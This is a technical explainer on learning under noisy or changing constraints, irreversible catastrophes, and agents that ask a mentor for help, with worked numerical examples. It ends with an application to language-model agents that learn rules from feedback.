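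Both kinds of guarantee also require the prior knowledge to be correct. If the agent believes that its baseline has a cost of 0.4 when the true cost is 0.49, the 80% mix above can have an expected cost of 0.57, which is over the limit from the first use.

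## When reports of violations are noisy

An agent can average out errors in reports of violations by repeating an action, as long as the rule is fixed. If the rule may change every round, the average mixes those errors with real changes, and each report concerns a rule that may never apply again. Aggarwal studies what an agent can still guarantee in this case.

The losses and constraints are adversarial, and at least one action satisfies every constraint. After each round, the learner receives estimates of the loss gradient, the constraint gradient and the constraint value at the action it took. Each estimate is right on average. The error in the constraint value has a standard deviation of at most σ and may depend on the errors in the gradients. The learner's benchmark is the best action that satisfies every constraint.

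The difficulty comes from the constraint value. The gradient shows the learner which way to move to reduce a breach, but not whether there is a breach. If an operator lowers every limit by 0.1, the gradients stay the same while the permitted actions change. (Raising every loss by 0.1 does no such harm, because the benchmark pays it too.)

Adding up the positive reports can overestimate the hard violation. Suppose an agent stays exactly on the limit for 10,000 rounds, and the reports have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. About half of the reports are positive, and they add up to about 2,000, although the true hard violation is 0.

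### Two worlds that look the same

Aggarwal proves that no learner can keep both regret and hard violation sublinear if it doesn't know how the errors behave. The proof uses two worlds, illustrated here using the shared resource with loss −x and σ = 0.5.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | always 0.5 | 0 or 1, by a coin toss each round |
| Report | true value plus or minus 0.5, by a coin toss | exact |
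| Largest always-feasible share | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that takes a share of 0.3 receives a report of +0.3 or −0.7 with equal probability in either world. The same is true of any other share, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart, however long it runs, and it behaves the same way in both.

For a general σ, let θ be the smaller of σ and 1/2. The error in world A is θ or −θ, and the limit in world B is 1/2 − θ or 1/2 + θ. Write y for the agent's share minus 1/2. In world A, its regret against a share of 1/2 is −y per round. In world B, its expected breach is

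V(y) = ½·max(0, y + θ) + ½·max(0, y − θ).

If y is between −θ and θ, then 2V(y) = y + θ, so −y + 2V(y) is exactly θ. Outside that range it is |y|, which is larger. Summing over T rounds gives

expected regret in A + 2 × expected hard violation in B ≥ θT.

If both quantities were below θT/3, the left side would be below θT. The larger of the two is therefore at least θT/3, which is about 1,670 for σ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds. An agent that always takes the same share gets:

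| Share | Regret in A | Expected hard violation in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2,500 |

A share of 1/3 meets the bound exactly, so this pair of worlds can't yield a stronger one.

The adversary is very weak. It tosses its coins before the run starts and never reacts to the agent. Either world would also be easy if the agent were told which one it was in. In world A it could average the reports to find the limit, and in world B it could drop to 0 as soon as it saw a limit of 0, so its hard violation would be at most 1. The agent fails because the reports don't show whether the variation comes from the rule or from the reporting. Aggarwal's learner gets only one report per round. Two reports with independent errors would quickly distinguish the worlds, since they would always agree in world B and disagree half the time in world A.

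One could object that a share of 1/2 is fine in both worlds because it obeys the limit on average. Stradi and colleagues take this view in their bounds for drifting rules. Those bounds apply to expected constraint values, so Aggarwal's impossibility result does not cover them. They note that if they counted actual breaches, violation would grow in proportion to T even for the optimal strategy. In world B, their measure assigns no violation to an agent that exceeds the limit by 0.5 in half of all rounds.

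### If the learner knows how the errors behave

If the learner knows that the errors are always Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it can distinguish a fixed limit from one that jumps, because jumps make the reports more spread out than the errors alone would. But small jumps take a long time to detect.

For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 in every round of one world, and 0.5 − s or 0.5 + s with equal probability in each round of a second. The average report is the same in both, but the variance is σ² in the first and σ² + s² in the second. Over T rounds, the learner can estimate the variance to within roughly σ²/√T, so it misses the jumps if s is below about σ/T^(1/4). It then loses an amount of order s per round, which adds up to order T^(3/4) when s is near that threshold.

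An adversary can hide larger jumps by making the variances equal as well. In the next pair of worlds that Aggarwal constructs, the limits are as follows:

- 0.5 − 0.887s or 0.5 + 0.887s, with probability 50% each;
- 0.5 − s or 0.5 + s, with probability 39% each, and otherwise exactly 0.5.

The k-th *moment* of a random quantity is the average of its k-th power. These two distributions have the same first, second and third moments, so the learner has to compare fourth moments, which are much harder to estimate. The jumps can now be of order σ/T^(1/8) without the learner noticing. The largest share that is always feasible depends on the lowest limit that can occur, so it is 0.5 − 0.887s in one world and 0.5 − s in the other. An agent that takes the larger share in the wrong world breaches the limit in 39% of rounds.

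Aggarwal extends this construction to distributions that share as many moments as the adversary likes. Gaussian errors blur the reports so much that only differences in the higher moments remain, and these are very faint. Matching more moments allows larger jumps, but it also brings the lowest limits of the two worlds closer together. The best balance gives a lower bound on the larger of regret and hard violation of order

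min(σ, 1) · T · (log log T / log T)².

This grows more slowly than T, but faster than T^0.99 or any other power of T with an exponent below 1. It allows rates such as T/log T, which would hardly help in practice.

The underlying statistical problem is estimating the endpoint of a distribution. Brunel, Klusowski and Yang prove in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements* (2018) that with Gaussian noise, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks only as a power of 1/log n, where n is the number of observations. Squaring n therefore reduces the error only by a constant factor.

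The constants in Aggarwal's bound are small, however. For σ = 0.5, the proofs guarantee that the larger of regret and hard violation is at least:

| Rounds | Unknown errors | Known Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 167,000 | 110 |
| 100,000,000 | 16,700,000 | 7,500 |

The true minimum for known errors may be higher, but these figures don't rule out a useful algorithm for runs of ordinary length. The argument also fails if the errors are bounded and the learner knows their distribution, because the learner can then work out the lowest limit from the most extreme reports.

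### LEDGER

Positive and negative errors partly cancel when added together, so their total over T rounds is typically of order σ√T. A learner can therefore still control budget violation, the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. The errors don't cancel in hard violation, which adds only the positive part of each round's overspend. In world B, an agent that always takes a share of 1/2 has an expected hard violation of 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, but an expected budget violation of about 60.

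Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, has expected regret of order √T and expected budget violation of order √(T log T), without requiring a strict-feasibility margin. It keeps a running balance Q of reported overspend, which starts at 0. In each round, it

1. sets the weight on the rule to w = α(exp(αQ) − 1), where α is a small constant of order √(log T / T),
2. takes its action and receives the three estimates,
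3. steps against the estimated loss gradient plus w times the estimated constraint gradient, and projects onto the known action set,
4. truncates the reported constraint value to the range from −1/α to 1/α, and
5. adds this value to the balance, subtracts a small deduction, and resets the balance to 0 if it has become negative.

The algorithm sets the weight before it receives the round's report. Otherwise, an error in the constraint value could affect the weight while a related error affects the gradient, and the two errors might not average out.

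The reset prevents early slack from offsetting later overspending. Ignoring the deductions, reports of 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give balances of 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.5. Without the reset, the balance would end at 0.3. The highest balance, 0.5, is the largest overspend over any run of consecutive reports.

The proof has to bound a potential that grows with the balance, and resetting a negative balance could increase that bound. Aggarwal uses the potential exp(αQ) − αQ − 1, which is flat at Q = 0, so a reset hardly changes it. The exponential potential that Sinha and Vaze used in 2024 has a positive slope at Q = 0, so each reset would add to the bound.

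The errors in the reports have limited variance but can occasionally be enormous, so truncation is used to limit how much a single report can change the weight. With a million rounds, σ = 1, and an action set of diameter 1 with gradients of length at most 1, α is about 0.00094. A single report of 10,000 would then multiply exp(αQ) by about 12,000. Truncating reports to about 1,060 limits that factor to about 2.7. Truncation biases the recorded values by no more than about 0.002 per round on average.

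When the weights grow, the algorithm has to take smaller steps, which increases regret. The deduction, which Aggarwal adapts from *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, exactly cancels this increase in the proof. The algorithm in that paper also keeps a signed balance, but it is given the exact constraint and never resets. The deductions make LEDGER's balance understate the overspend, but only by a total of order √(T log T).

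The rest of the proof follows the one for exact reports and keeps the balance below order log T / α, which is √(T log T). The errors in the reports add at most 4σ√T in expectation. If the learner doesn't know T, it can keep the same rates by restarting the algorithm after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds.

The constants are again large. With the values above, the bounds are:

| Rounds | Budget violation | Budget violation per round | Regret per round |
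|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,282 | 1.13 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 130,408 | 0.13 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000,000 | 441,717 | 0.044 | 0.0013 |

No breach can exceed 1 in this setting, so the budget bound is trivially true until round 12,607. Aggarwal warns that the bounds "are not safety certificates at moderate horizons". The learner also has to know an upper limit on σ. If it assumes a limit of 8 when σ is 1, the guarantee still holds but is trivially true for the first 190,000 rounds. There is no guarantee if the learner assumes a limit below σ.

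### The price of a smaller budget

No algorithm with regret of order √T can remove the logarithm from the budget bound. Aggarwal proves this with two fixed rules. The first has constraint value ρ(x − 1) and permits every share up to 1. The second has constraint value ρx and permits only a share of 0. Their gradients are identical, and their average reports differ by ρ.

With Gaussian errors, an agent needs about σ²/ρ² rounds to notice this difference. But if it wrongly concludes that only 0 is permitted, it may lose 1 in every remaining round. To keep its expected regret at √T, it must limit the probability of this mistake to about 1/√T, which takes about log T times as many rounds, or σ² log T/ρ². If ρ is about σ√(log T / T), the agent needs the whole run to decide. When the strict rule applies, it overspends by about ρT = σ√(T log T) over that run.

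The exact trade-off, if B is a guaranteed limit on expected budget violation of at most T/2, is that worst-case regret is at least

(T/4) · exp(−4B²/(σ²T)).

If B is a fixed multiple of √T, the exponent doesn't depend on T, so regret grows in proportion to T. With σ = 1 and 100 million rounds, holding budget violation to √T = 10,000 means regret of at least 458,000 in the worst case. Keeping regret below 10,000 requires accepting a budget violation of at least 14,000. In this example, a budget 40% larger might be enough to avoid the change from √T to linear regret.

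The same bound applies to terminal violation, so letting early slack offset later overspending doesn't help. Telling the agent that a share of 0 is permitted doesn't help either, because that share meets the strict rule with no room to spare. It is much more useful to know an action that satisfies the rule with a margin. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh use such an action in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) to avoid all violation of a fixed linear rule with high probability, despite noisy reports.

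The rates compared below are for algorithms with regret of order √T. The upper bounds for exact reports come from Sarkar and Chakrabartty and omit a factor that depends on the dimension.

| Measure | Exact reports | Known Gaussian errors | Unknown errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard violation | at most √T | at least T(log log T / log T)² | T |
| Budget violation | at most √T | √(T log T) | √(T log T) |

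Noise therefore worsens the result for a budget by only a factor of √(log T), but it makes hard violation proportional, or nearly proportional, to the length of the run.

### When a rule is really a budget

Budget violation is the size of the reserve an agent needs, as in the earlier battery example, so it suits energy and credit, where later savings refill the reserve. It also suits many rate limits, which give each user a store of requests that refills steadily up to a cap. Meter readings are often noisy, so LEDGER's assumptions are realistic.

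The guarantee concerns the expected size of the reserve, so a reserve of that size may be too small in a particular run. The bound alone guarantees only that a reserve ten times as large would be too small in at most a tenth of runs.

A fixed budget with no top-ups is a different case. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) contrasts constrained online learning with *bandits with knapsacks*, a model in which the learner may stop once its budget runs out. Where stopping is possible, it is a simpler safeguard than any bound on overspending, but an agent with noisy measurements of its spending may not notice in time that the money is gone.

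A budget is a poor measure if each breach harms someone. A system that gives one patient too much of a drug can't make up for it by giving the next patient too little. In world B, the agent that always takes 1/2 breaches the limit about 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds, but its budget violation is only about 60, which would make it look safe even if each breach harmed someone.

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy argue in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) that methods which let cautious rounds offset breaches can't guarantee safety. They make the same criticism of bounds on hard violation, which still permit breaches. Their algorithm never breaches a rule, but it requires rules that change slowly, a strict-feasibility margin in every round, a safe starting action and exact reports. In the shared-resource example, an agent can safely take 0.49 if the last limit was 0.5 and limits move by at most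 0.01 per round. If the report of that limit could be wrong by 0.5, the agent could not be sure that any positive share was safe.

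## Violations that cannot be undone

Every bound on total violation discussed so far assumes that the run continues after a breach, but some breaches end it. A surgical robot that kills a patient can't make up for it in later operations, and an agent that destroys the machine it controls has no later rounds in which to act more safely.

### Survival and total violation

Suppose a breach of size v is fatal with probability v. If v_t is the breach in round t, the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is

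(1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_T).

This is at most e^(−V), where V is the hard violation. With V = 1, survival depends on the size of the individual breaches:

| Breaches | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| One of 1 | 0 |
| Two of 0.5 | 25% |
| Ten of 0.1 | 35% |
| 1,000 of 0.001 | 37% |

Many small breaches are the best case, but survival still stays below 1/e, or about 37%. Yet a hard violation of 1 would be an excellent result for most of the algorithms above. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the usual rates give:

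| Hard violation | Total | Chance of survival, at most |
|---|---|---|
| log T | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| T^(1/4) | 10 | 0.005% |
| T^(1/3) | 22 | 1 in 2 billion |
| √T | 100 | e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44) |

In the last row, the average breach is only 0.01 per round. As the run gets longer, both the average breach and the chance of survival, e^(−√T), get smaller.

The probability of survival is also at least 1 − V, where V is the total violation. An agent that must survive with 99% probability can therefore aim for a total violation of 0.01, which over 10,000 rounds is an average of one millionth per round.

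These figures assume that the risk is proportional to the size of the breach. If a breach of size v carried a risk of v² instead, 10,000 breaches of 0.01 would leave a 37% chance of survival. If only breaches above a certain size were fatal, the total size of the breaches would hardly matter, and it would make more sense to bound the largest one.

### Traps

An agent without prior knowledge can find out which actions are fatal only by trying them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a, but earns 0 forever once it takes action b. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. However the agent chooses in round 1, it has at least a 50% chance of earning 0 forever in one of the two environments, and its expected regret there grows in proportion to the length of the run. Kosoy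 calls a state that forces such regret a *trap*. The earlier example of a fixed rule that either caps the agent's share or sets a minimum has the same structure, except that the agent could obey that rule from round 2 on.

Most theorists exclude traps by assuming either that the agent can recover from any mistake or that the environment resets after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under such assumptions for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

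The more modest goal of asymptotic optimality doesn't help. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, it eventually does about as well as possible from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard automatically, because its actions no longer make any difference. Even so, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that pursuing this goal leads to destruction or incapacity with probability 1.

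Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever. Any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself.

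The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n times, although the opportunity keeps returning.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the next attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, and if it is the real one, the agent falls far short of the optimum every time it passes up the opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try again, and by the same argument it must do so infinitely often.
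4. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero.

A similar theorem covers agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

The theorem gives no timescale for destruction, which could take longer than anyone cares about. It also concerns agents that must do well in every computable environment. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may sensibly stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent begins with a 50% belief that the date will never come. If it tries the second action in round 100 and gets nothing, this belief rises to 99%. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent prefers the certain 0.5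 and may never get the better reward. Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable, and one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Kosoy addresses this problem by letting the agent delegate any decision to an advisor, or mentor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. In the two-environment example, a mentor who never enters traps reveals the safe action the first time the agent delegates.

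The mentor needn't be very good. It must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability above some ε > 0. A mentor that picks safe actions at random can meet both conditions.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a stretch of rounds. It takes each action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise, it delegates to the mentor.

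Kosoy uses a discount factor γ in place of a fixed number of rounds, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Regret is of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million rounds, these powers alone would give 100 delegations and a regret of one million, but the factors multiplying them are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound guarantees nothing for horizons below about 46 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

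Cohen and colleagues replace the finite list with all computable environments. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. Its probability of deferring tends to zero, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. However, only its exploration is safe, and it can still enter a trap while following the plan it estimates to be best.

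*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this danger by making the agent pessimistic. The agent collects the most probable explanations of its experience until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those explanations. Given a suitable class of explanations, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. For example, if a reactor has never overheated, the agent will almost certainly not let it overheat unless the mentor has done so first. The designers don't have to specify the event in advance, but the calculation is intractable in general.

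### Payoffs as survival probabilities

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) avoids this calculation by using distances between situations. In each round, the agent sees a description of its situation, then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of surviving the whole run, as in the calculation above.

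Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to tend to zero as the planned run length T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. Regret can shrink even though risk can only accumulate during a run, because an agent that expects a longer run can be more careful in every round.

Unlike the learners in earlier sections, this agent gets no report on its own actions. People can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was, so the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new situation, it assumes *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's answer from situation x′ instead of the mentor's answer for x, its payoff changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

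### Why occasional questions are not enough

Local generalization isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if each situation is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the whole sequence in advance.

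The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into f equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action's risk rises steadily from zero at the edges of a section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

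For example, suppose the agent asks q questions and there are 2q sections. At least half of the sections then never get a question, and in those the agent is wrong about half the time. The average risk of a wrong action is L/(4f), or L/(8q), so the total risk over T rounds is about

T × ½ × ½ × L/(8q) = LT/(32q).

For a million rounds and L = 1, this gives:

| Questions | Total risk | Chance of survival |
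|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 73% |

The total risk stays bounded only if the number of questions grows in proportion to T.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, wrong actions would carry too little risk. Even an agent that was wrong every time would face a risk of at most L/(2T) per round, so it would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1.

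### Mentors whose behaviour the agent can learn

This construction requires the mentor's behaviour to become more intricate as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the measure of difficulty used in ordinary mistake counting. A finite *VC dimension* is also enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which the class allows every combination of answers. For a single hidden limit, the VC dimension is 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

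Their algorithm combines ordinary learning with a test of familiarity:

1. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy. At random times it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. In each round, it draws a policy according to these weights and notes which action the policy recommends.
3. If the mentor gave that same answer in a sufficiently close situation, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks.

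The first two steps limit the number of mistakes, and the third limits how much each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one number describes each situation, L = 1, and the run lasts a million rounds. If we ignore logarithms and constants, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. The agent asks about 100,000 questions to achieve this, one for every ten rounds.

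If n numbers describe a situation, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithms and other factors.

### The familiarity test on a valve

Suppose an agent controls a pressure valve, and the mentor holds the valve shut at readings below 0.62 and releases it at higher ones. The agent takes an action only if the mentor has chosen the same action at a reading within 0.1 of the current one. L is 0.2.

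| Reading | Recommended action | Nearest reading with that answer | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | hold | none | asks, and the mentor holds |
| 0.36 | hold | 0.30 | holds |
| 0.80 | release | none | asks, and the mentor releases |
| 0.55 | hold | 0.30, too far | asks, and the mentor holds |
| 0.64 | hold | 0.55 | holds, which is a mistake |
| 0.63 | release | 0.80, too far | asks, and the mentor releases |

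The mistake at 0.64 adds at most 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 to the risk, because the mentor held the valve shut at a reading 0.09 away. If the maximum distance had been 0.05, the agent would have asked the mentor instead.

The test can cause at most 20 unnecessary questions here. Whenever the mentor confirms a recommendation to hold, the reading is more than 0.1 from every earlier reading with that answer. At most ten such readings fit between 0 and 1, and the same limit applies to releasing. Every other question the test causes corrects a wrong recommendation. With ten sensors instead of one, the limit would be in the billions.

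### When actions change what happens next

The 2024 result compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of situations, and survival is the only goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must also earn rewards, whose actions affect which situations arise, and that never gets a reset. The mentor and the agent start in the same place but then follow their own paths. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent falls into one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret is T − 1.

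The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

- The first starts with a learner that hears the mentor's answer in every round, and lets it hear only a random selection of k answers on average. This multiplies its bound on mistakes by about T/k.
- The second adds the familiarity test, which turns a bound on mistakes into a bound on extra risk.
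- The third converts extra risk into lost reward. If the total extra risk is at most R in every problem of this kind, regret is at most (T + 1)R.

The third reduction works because R also limits how far the agent's probabilities of being in various states can differ from the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most R per round from being in worse states and at most R in total from taking worse actions. An agent that falls into a trap early can lose nearly T. A total risk that shrinks as T grows is therefore enough for sublinear regret, but a constant risk is not.

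Ignoring logarithms and other factors, extra risk is now of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and both regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The two papers compare as follows for a million rounds:

| Numbers describing a situation | Extra risk, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
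| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

When one number describes each situation, the 2025 agent loses about 3% of the possible reward and asks in about 3% of the rounds. With ten numbers, it asks in more than half the rounds and still has an extra risk of about one half. It asks so often mainly because it must gather answers throughout the space of situations. Irreversible mistakes may not be the main reason for these slow rates. Plaut and colleagues note that an older bound by Ortner and Ryabko for recoverable mistakes has the same exponent.

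Kosoy's method avoids this dependence on dimension, but only when the numbers of states and hypotheses are finite. It also lets the agent outperform a poor mentor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

### How good the mentor has to be

Matching the mentor is of little use if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in each round has only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds, so almost any agent would have low regret compared with the mentor. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

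The mentor must also be consistent. In both papers the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows, so the model excludes a tired supervisor who answers the same question differently on two days. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that human annotators follow a policy in a known class. For a related problem, where the learner has to find a nearly optimal policy, it sketches a proof that an expert from outside the class may be of little use. In tasks of H steps, some classes of up to 2^H policies require a number of queries proportional to the size of the class, which can be about a million policies when H is 20. The expert in this construction is optimal, so the difficulty comes from the mismatch between the expert's policy and the class.

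Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and intervenes may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have carried out. If the agent instead asks the mentor what to do, it does not rely on the mentor to spot the danger in the agent's plan.

### Knowing which situations are similar

The familiarity test depends on a good measure of distance. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped between those sizes, treating them alike could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable description of the two cases would place them far apart. The agent only needs to know how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in which it has asked for help, not the whole description or the value of L.

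This weakens the assumption, but the agent still has to measure that distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is a major open problem. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, but the guaranteed risk is proportional to L, so an operator who doesn't know L can't tell how safe a particular run will be.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's answer could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general, even when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are well spread.

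### When no mentor is available

In these models the mentor answers every question immediately, but a backup driver may not be able to respond that quickly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, but leave this to future work.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces asking with abstaining. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive at a familiar reference point and changes by at most L per unit of distance. As in apple tasting, the agent learns nothing when it abstains.

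Caution is necessary in this model. If the average distance from the reference point is infinite, as it is for some distributions with frequent extreme values, an agent that always acts in round 1 can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is at distance T, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret, because acting even once might lose about LT and never acting might forgo a reward of T.

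For independent draws from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds ln T. It divides the region inside that limit into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful. If one number describes the situation, regret is at most of order

T^(2/3)·(ln T)² + T × (the probability of a distance above ln T).

This bound is sublinear, but always abstaining has a regret of at most T. Even ignoring constants and the second term, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds.

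The agent also accepts some harm while it learns. Over a million rounds with L = 1, it acts at distances of up to about 14, where a single action can lose nearly 14. Liaw and Plaut treat such a loss as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that any error in their model becomes recoverable if the run is long enough. The algorithm therefore protects the agent from a loss comparable to everything it could earn in the run, but not from a smaller violation that would end the run.

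## AI agents that learn their rules from feedback

An agent built on a language model often learns of a rule only after it has acted, as these theorems assume. It deletes a file, opens an account or posts a message, and then a colleague objects, a site suspends the account or an operator sends a correction. The theorems apply to the agent only to the extent that their other assumptions also hold.

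### From the theory to an agent

The action is anything the agent does that a rule could forbid, such as making a tool call, sending a message or using a share of computing time. The rule is the restriction in force at that moment, whether or not anyone has written it down. The loss measures how badly the agent does its task. A round is one action and the report about it, so a task with 40 tool calls can contain 40 rounds.

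Reports differ in when they arrive and how much they reveal:

| Report | When it arrives | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refused tool call | Before the action takes effect | This call isn't allowed, often without a reason |
| Correction | After the action | What the agent should have done |
| Sanction | After the action | Someone thinks it broke a rule, but not always which one |
| Complaint | Late, if at all | At least one person minded |
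| Silence | Never | Almost nothing |

A refused tool call does the least harm, because the system checks the rule before the call runs. The agent loses a step but doesn't break the rule. Such checks work only for rules that someone has turned into code.

Operators also react to what an agent does, and regret does not account for this. Aggarwal states the convention that the benchmark action is judged by the rules that actually came up, not those that would have come up if the agent had played it. Suppose an operator allows a share of 0.5 but permanently cuts the limit to 0.1 after the first breach. An agent takes 0.6, then 0.5, and then 0.1 for the rest of 1,000 rounds. Its regret is −0.9, which looks excellent, but taking 0.5 from the start would have kept the higher limit and earned about 400 more. For an agent that can lose its permissions, low regret may therefore hide most of the reward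 lost through a breach.

### Where the assumptions hold

The learners with the best bounds on violation treat every reported rule as permanent, so their set of permitted actions can only shrink. But real operators also relax rules. If an operator closes a shared server for a weekend, such an agent will never use the server again. Its guarantees still hold only because they compare it with a benchmark limited to actions that are always permitted, which excludes the server too.

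Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, instead let the benchmark change its action every round, as long as it obeys that round's rule. The guarantee weakens as the total distance the benchmark moves, P, increases. If reports arrive immediately and the learner knows P, regret is at most of order √((1+P)T), and the bound on hard violation is larger by a factor of log T. If an operator changes the limit ten times in a million rounds, and the best share moves by 0.5 each time, P is 5. The regret bound is then about 2,400, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for a fixed benchmark. A learner that doesn't know P gets weaker bounds, about 6,000 for regret and 32,000 for hard violation. Abdullah and colleagues also assume that the losses and rules are fixed before the run begins, which excludes an operator who reacts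 to the agent.

A moving benchmark doesn't need an action that is permitted in every round. It still doesn't help an agent with the coin-tossing operator, who either caps the share at 0.4 or requires at least 0.6, because the benchmark would have to move about 0.1 per round on average and the bounds would grow in proportion to T. Even doing nothing, which for most agents is the obvious candidate for an action that is always permitted, can break a rule. An agent that abandons a database migration halfway may lock customers out, and one that watches a safety alarm must not stop reporting.

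Feedback is rarely exact or complete. Noise alone can make it impossible to keep both regret and hard violation sublinear. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) describes agents in a simulated household where they must stand in front of an object before using it and can't hold two objects at once. Agents that don't know these rules often get only the reply "Nothing happened", from which they can't tell whether they broke a rule or which one, and they tend to get stuck in loops.

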